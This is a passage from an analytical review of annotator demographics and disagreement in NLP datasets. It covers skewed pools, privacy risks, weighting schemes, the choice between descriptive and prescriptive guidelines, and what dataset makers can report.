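Few people made these judgements. Twelve annotators represented India, four for each of three languages, and all those who worked in Hindi or Tamil were Hindu. Nine of the researchers, eight of them graduate students, annotated the Korean-language responses. The Singapore pool had nine Malay-language and six Tamil-language annotators but no group of Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group.

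Singapore also had some of the highest agreement in the project, with alpha above 0.91, compared with 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. But we can't tell from Singapore's alpha whether Chinese Singaporeans would have agreed. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the pools were skewed and say that one label cannot represent a whole country.

The design also allows almost no comparison between groups. Fewer than 1 per cent of the text and image pairs appear in more than one country, so there are almost no items on which Koreans and Pakistanis, for example, could disagree. Asking each country's annotators to judge a sample of the other countries' items would fix this, but it would mean asking people about customs they may not know.

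Parrish and colleagues built an automated judge to extend the human annotations to more responses. For the AI systems that broke the rules least often, it missed 61 to 68 per cent of the violations that people had found. The researchers do not recommend it as a replacement for local annotators.

### The cost of asking, and the risk to those who answer

Ratings are often cheap, but finding people from a small group to give them can be expensive. Pei and Jurgens paid annotators $12 an hour, and a typical annotator rated 50 comments in 13 minutes, which comes to about five cents a rating before platform fees. At that rate, five ratings from one group for each of 1,500 comments would cost $390. But if the group makes up 1 per cent of a platform's users and the developer cannot select people by background, the developer would have to pay for a hundred times as many ratings, or $39,000. Selection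 solves this only if the platform records the attribute and enough members of the group use the platform. If too few do, a handful of people have to provide most of the ratings, and what is reported as the group's view is mostly theirs.

Background information is also hard to get from people who have reason to withhold it. More than 95 per cent of Pei and Jurgens's annotators filled in the questionnaire on offensiveness. They had read why the researchers wanted the information and could choose not to disclose it. But in *Pluralis*, 34 of 107 contributors in Singapore and South Korea answered an anonymous survey.

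People who do answer risk being identified, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that this becomes easier as a dataset records more about its annotators. In the POPQUORN offensiveness data, 251 annotators remained after Occhipinti and colleagues removed the rarest categories. Their gender, age group, race and level of education could combine in 144 ways, which leaves fewer than two people per combination on average. Someone who knows these four facts about a colleague, and knows that the colleague took part, may be able to find all of that colleague's offensiveness ratings.

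The danger is greatest for members of small groups, because their combinations of traits are most likely to be unique. A developer can protect them by merging categories, for example by publishing "other" instead of a particular ethnicity, but then nobody can tell from the data whether annotators of that ethnicity disagreed. Publishing only group averages is safer for large groups, but the average for a group with one member is that person's answer.

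## Does disagreement between groups measure a dataset's quality?

Disagreement between groups cannot measure a dataset's quality, because the same amount can come from a careful survey of people with different views or from instructions that nobody understood. A developer who still wanted to use it as a measure could aim for the least disagreement possible, the most possible, or the amount found in the target population. There is a good argument for each aim, but each is wrong for at least one dataset.

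### Is less disagreement better?

The best argument for wanting little disagreement between groups is that the labels then do not depend on who was hired. In the study of facial expressions by Wong and colleagues, agreement about sadness was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and only slightly lower, at 0.47, for pairs with one annotator from each city. A developer could therefore hire in either city and expect much the same labels for sadness.

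But the developer knows this only because both cities took part. For contentment, annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another but not with those in Mexico City. A developer who started in Kuala Lumpur and then added Mexico City would see agreement become a sharp split. If less disagreement meant higher quality, leaving Mexico City out would improve the dataset, even though the labels from Kuala Lumpur would be the same either way.

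One new annotator can sharply lower a group's agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 on whether texts showed stigma. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67 per cent of the items, and the other two in 30 and 25 per cent. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or may have noticed things the others had learned to overlook. In either case, removing the newcomer would probably have restored the score.

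### Is more disagreement better?

More disagreement between groups does not necessarily mean that a dataset is more diverse or better. But if groups in the target population are known to differ, a dataset in which they never disagree has probably missed somebody. Keeping annotations separate is also useful, because a developer can combine them later but cannot recover minority views from a single label.

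Suppose a developer asks annotators in two countries to rate comments from 1 to 5, without explaining which end of the scale is bad. The annotators all have the same opinion of every comment, but they use the scale the way their own schools do. They give the worst comments a 5 in the country where 1 is the best school mark, and a 1 in the country where 5 is the best. Alpha within each country is 1, and if the ratings are centred on 3, XRR between the countries is −1. The pool is diverse and the disagreement could hardly be greater, but all of it arises because the guidelines didn't explain the scale.

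Real projects have milder versions of this problem. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) concerns sentiment labels for political texts in Setswana. In every batch, annotators most often confused "negative" with "neutral", which makes sense because speakers often criticise indirectly. In the fifth to seventh batches, agreement fell because annotators confused all the labels with one another more often. The paper attributes this to a deteriorating process, but a measure that treated more disagreement as better would rank these batches highest.

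Missing annotations can also look like a different view. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. If that person had been the only member of a group, the group would have appeared to see very little emotion in the texts.

### Should a dataset match its target population?

Matching the target population is the easiest of the three aims to defend, because it does not treat disagreement as good or bad in itself. If 30 per cent of the population would call a comment offensive, about 30 per cent of annotators should label it offensive, and groups of annotators should differ as much as the same groups do in the population.

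Survey researchers already know how to correct an unbalanced sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt their method to annotation. Each annotator in group s gets the weight

w(s) = P(s) / S(s)

where P(s) is the group's share of the population and S(s) is its share of the annotator pool. Suppose two groups are equally large in the population, but a comment has six annotators from group A and three from group B. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Each B annotation therefore counts twice as much as an A annotation, which the developer can achieve by copying it once.

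Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half stricter than average and half more lenient. They trained models on a balanced pool, on pools with too few strict annotators, and on a pool corrected by copying strict annotators' labels. For offensive language, the unbalanced pools made the models' predicted probabilities less accurate, and copying fixed this. The models' yes-or-no decisions were about equally good with every pool, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not help on the full set of tweets.

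The simulation favors the method because the strict annotators who took part behave just like those who are missing. In a real project, copying one Black annotator's answer assumes that another Black annotator would have given the same answer. If a group has no annotators, S(s) is zero and the weight is undefined.

It is also hard to know whether a dataset matches its population. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, point out that a typical dataset is a collection of samples, one per item, each too small to represent the population's beliefs about that item. They pool annotations from similar items, which helps only if people react to those items in similar ways. A dataset can also match the population's amount of disagreement but not its views. If 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men in the population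 object to a comment, a dataset with the two percentages reversed has the same gap between the groups. The developer can check for this only with a separate survey of the population, not with a score calculated from the dataset.

Even a perfect match with the public's views can be the wrong aim. If half the public believed that antibiotics cure colds, a dataset that reproduced this split would be an accurate record of public opinion but a bad source of medical advice.

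The developer also has to choose the population. Kraus and Kroll chose a product's users when they compared two filters meant to keep controversial questions from a company's chatbot. The filters disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions. They showed 50 of the questions that only the stricter filter had blocked to 80 people recruited to resemble the users. Alpha was 0.21, but people thought most of the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter filter. The low alpha did not make the data useless, because they wanted to know how opinions were distributed. A bigger weakness is that they never asked whether people wanted such questions blocked.

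### What did the developer ask for?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one standard whether or not they agree with it, as a platform needs them to when it enforces a content policy.

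Suppose seven of ten women and three of ten men call a post hateful. What these same numbers show about the dataset's quality depends on the question the annotators were asked. If it was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", the difference is a finding about the annotators and doesn't need fixing. If it was whether the post meets a written definition, there should be one answer, and ten of the twenty annotators got it wrong whichever answer that is. Either they misapplied the definition or the definition does not settle the case, and in both cases the developer has a problem to fix.

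Röttger and colleagues tested how much the guidelines matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three sets of 20 annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal feelings, so a developer cannot make a task prescriptive just by adding a sentence about what counts as hate speech. Both groups' agreement scores were low, but they would probably be higher for ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

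Annotators can agree closely under prescriptive guidelines without sharing the view in them. A woman who finds a post hateful may correctly mark it as acceptable because the criteria allow it. Readers therefore have to look at the guidelines, and at who wrote them, to learn whose views such a dataset holds. Röttger and colleagues count it as an advantage that outsiders can read the guidelines and challenge them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each annotation relied on. If two groups then disagree, the developer can see whether they applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

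Many datasets fall between the two kinds. Röttger and colleagues describe one that gave annotators eleven criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag. If groups disagree over that criterion, nobody can tell whether the disagreement reflects their beliefs or a failure to follow instructions.

### Why scores from different datasets are hard to compare

Even two datasets with the same kind of guidelines can have very different scores without any difference in their annotators' views.

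Agreement scores such as alpha depend on how often each answer occurs. In *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, annotators were unanimous in 98 per cent of cases on one question, yet alpha was only 0.13, probably because nearly all the answers were the same. On another question, they were unanimous in only 72 per cent of cases, but alpha was slightly higher, at 0.17. When a developer adds or removes one kind of item, the balance of answers changes, and so does alpha.

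Agreement also depends on the labels or rating scale annotators use. In *Challenges in Annotation of useR Data for UbiquitOUs Systems* (2018), people labelled actions with two software tools. With a simple set of labels, average agreement was 0.41 for one tool and 0.34 for the other. With a more complex set, it fell to 0.31 and 0.17. Converting a scale to yes or no can also create or remove a difference between groups. If everyone in one group rates a comment 2 and everyone in another rates it 3, the groups disagree completely when 3 counts as offensive and agree completely when only 4 does.

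When a dataset has few annotators, its results can depend heavily on who they are, and adding more items doesn't fix this. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate the emojis that eight AI models chose for 290 sentences. Removing one annotator changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases, and one model ranged from first place to last. Only adding annotators reduces the effect of their disagreement about which models are better, so no number of extra sentences would have produced a reliable ranking. They estimate that they would have needed 27 annotators. Even that may be too few, because their formula seems to treat the observed differences between the models as real, although the annotators' disagreement was large enough to explain them all. The same problem arises when comparing a group across two datasets if only three people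 represent it in each.

Finally, a dataset can show disagreement between groups only if its developer recorded the annotators' groups. Alpha alone does not show whether the people who disagree belong to different groups. Xu and colleagues list similar alphas for the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues (0.27) and the DICES conversations (0.24), but the toxicity data distinguish 2,535 combinations of demographic traits, with five annotations per comment, while the DICES data distinguish 48, with 123 annotations per conversation. Xu and colleagues take the low alpha of the toxicity ratings as a sign of systematic disagreement, but the DICES ratings have an even lower alpha, and demographics predict them only weakly.

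Wong and colleagues therefore recommend comparing pools on the same items. When they kept the videos, platform and questions the same, agreement about contemplation was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, so the difference must come from the annotators. A developer can make a similar comparison on a small scale by having a trusted group re-annotate a random sample of the dataset. If the original annotators agree with each other much more than the trusted ones do, Wong and colleagues suggest checking for collusion or oversimplified guidelines.

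### A score that developers could raise at will

If funders or reviewers rewarded a high group association index, a developer could get one without recruiting anybody. Suppose the members of group A always agree with one another, as do the members of group B, and the two groups disagree on 100 of 1,000 comments. The developer could raise the index by discarding some of the 900 comments on which the groups agree.

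| Comments kept | Both groups say yes | Both say no | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | XRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |

The index rises from 1.25 to 2 although no annotator has changed an answer. The smaller dataset is arguably worse, since a model trained on it would learn that the groups disagree about a quarter of all comments rather than a tenth. A developer rewarded for a low score could instead discard the 100 disputed comments, and both groups would then score 1. Developers of nine datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* discarded items with disagreement, though presumably to get cleaner labels.

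Choosing divisive items is often reasonable. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark for inferring facts about speakers from text, includes more of the items on which an AI model's predictions differed from the existing labels, in order to make the test difficult. The paper reports that the benchmark contains an unusual number of ambiguous or mislabelled items. The selection misleads only readers who take the resulting disagreement as typical of ordinary material.

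### Whose views should count?

Suppose a developer has avoided all these problems and knows that 70 per cent of a targeted group, but only 20 per cent of everyone else, find a comment offensive. The developer now knows whose views the annotations contain, but whether the label should be "offensive" is a normative question that more data will not answer. According to Xu and Jurgens, most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without defining what outcome would be fair.

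One answer is to weight everyone equally. This is appealing for something like a community's own rules, where all members' views are important, as Fleisig and colleagues argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. It also spares the developer from deciding who deserves special attention. But "equally" can mean several things. Suppose one of five groups makes up 10 per cent of the population and 5 per cent of the annotators. That group gets 5 per cent of the influence if annotators count equally, 10 per cent if members of the population do, and 20 per cent if groups do.

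A more serious objection is that a small group can have an equal vote and lose every time. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts following the majority with rules that try to spread satisfaction evenly. If eight people disagree with two on ten comments, majority labels match the eight on all ten and the two on none. If each side instead decides five of the labels, everyone agrees with five, but the average falls from eight to five, and similar comments may receive opposite labels. A defender of equal weighting can reasonably reply that losing a fair vote is not in itself an injustice, though this reply is weaker when the vote is about abuse aimed at the losers.

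Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) that the people a text targets deserve particular attention, because they suffer the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it. They built a model with two parts. One predicts which group a text targets, and the other predicts how offensive each annotator would rate the text, using the annotator's demographics and answers to questions about online content. Together, the two parts estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the text. The average error in estimating the members' mean rating was 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

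However, the model first has to identify the group each comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right targets for 58 and at least some of them for 81. Each comment also had only five annotators, so the targeted group's "mean rating" may often have been one person's rating.

Giving priority to the targets of a text also raises objections of principle, because developers still have to decide which targets deserve it. The targets in the analysis included people described as racist, and hardly anyone would give racists the final say over comments that insult racists. Some texts have two targets, such as a claim that one group harms another, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach handles these less well.

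Members of a targeted group may also disagree with each other, as the annotators recruited by Chance and colleagues did over reclaimed slurs. This means no one member can supply the correct label, but it doesn't show that outsiders' views should count for as much. A developer can give the whole range of members' answers more weight than outsiders' answers. Fleisig and colleagues also predict how much members will disagree, and suggest treating the texts that divide them with extra care. Annotation still takes effort from members. Of the 54 people who volunteered for the study by Chance and colleagues, only 21 finished the annotation task, and the others may have had different views.

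Giving priority to the group a text targets is most convincing as a reason to review the text again. If that group disagrees with the majority, the developer can collect more annotations from the group or send the text to a human moderator, as Fleisig and colleagues propose. Using the group's predicted opinion as the label is much harder to defend, given how often the model misidentifies the group. Developers who simply take a majority vote also answer the normative question, usually without saying so.

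### What a dataset's makers can report

*CrowdWorkSheets* already asks developers whether they studied patterns of disagreement. Their answers are more useful if they state what claim each figure can support.

| What the makers report | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The exact question and guidelines | Whether a group difference counts as a finding or a defect |
| How they chose the items | Whether the scores apply to ordinary material or only to divisive material |
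| Each group's share of the pool and of the target population | Which groups have too few annotators, though not what those groups think |
| Alpha and XRR for each group, with margins of error and the number of annotators | Whether members agreed more with one another than with everyone else on these items |
| Each group's agreement with the released labels, and whether it was stricter or more lenient than they are | Whose judgements the labels resemble most |
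| Results of repeated items and control questions | How much of the disagreement may be noise |
| How many annotators they removed from each group, and why | Whether quality checks changed whose views remain |
| How they combined annotations, and why | Whose views they decided should count |

Reporting alpha and XRR separately is safer than reporting only the group association index, which can change sharply when a few annotators leave. Prabhakaran and colleagues tentatively found that sentiment labels were slightly closer to White annotators' judgements than to Black annotators'. A dataset's makers can report such a gap, but they cannot conclude that a dataset with a smaller gap is better.

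In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues recommend also publishing how many items each annotator labelled, the limits the dataset's makers placed on acceptable answers, and their reasons for discarding data. Answers such as "unclear" should be counted separately. In the emotion dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied, annotators marked the example as too unclear to judge in 3,411 of the 211,225 annotations. Treating these as "no emotion" would record a judgement that nobody made.

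*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) is a plain example of such a report. Its annotators, who labelled events in videos, were volunteers aged 18 to 50 from one university. According to the documentation, their backgrounds could have affected their judgements, they do not represent every community that video analysis may affect, and their consensus is not objective truth. A developer who wants to use the labels elsewhere can use this information to decide whom to ask next, though it does not make the labels more representative.
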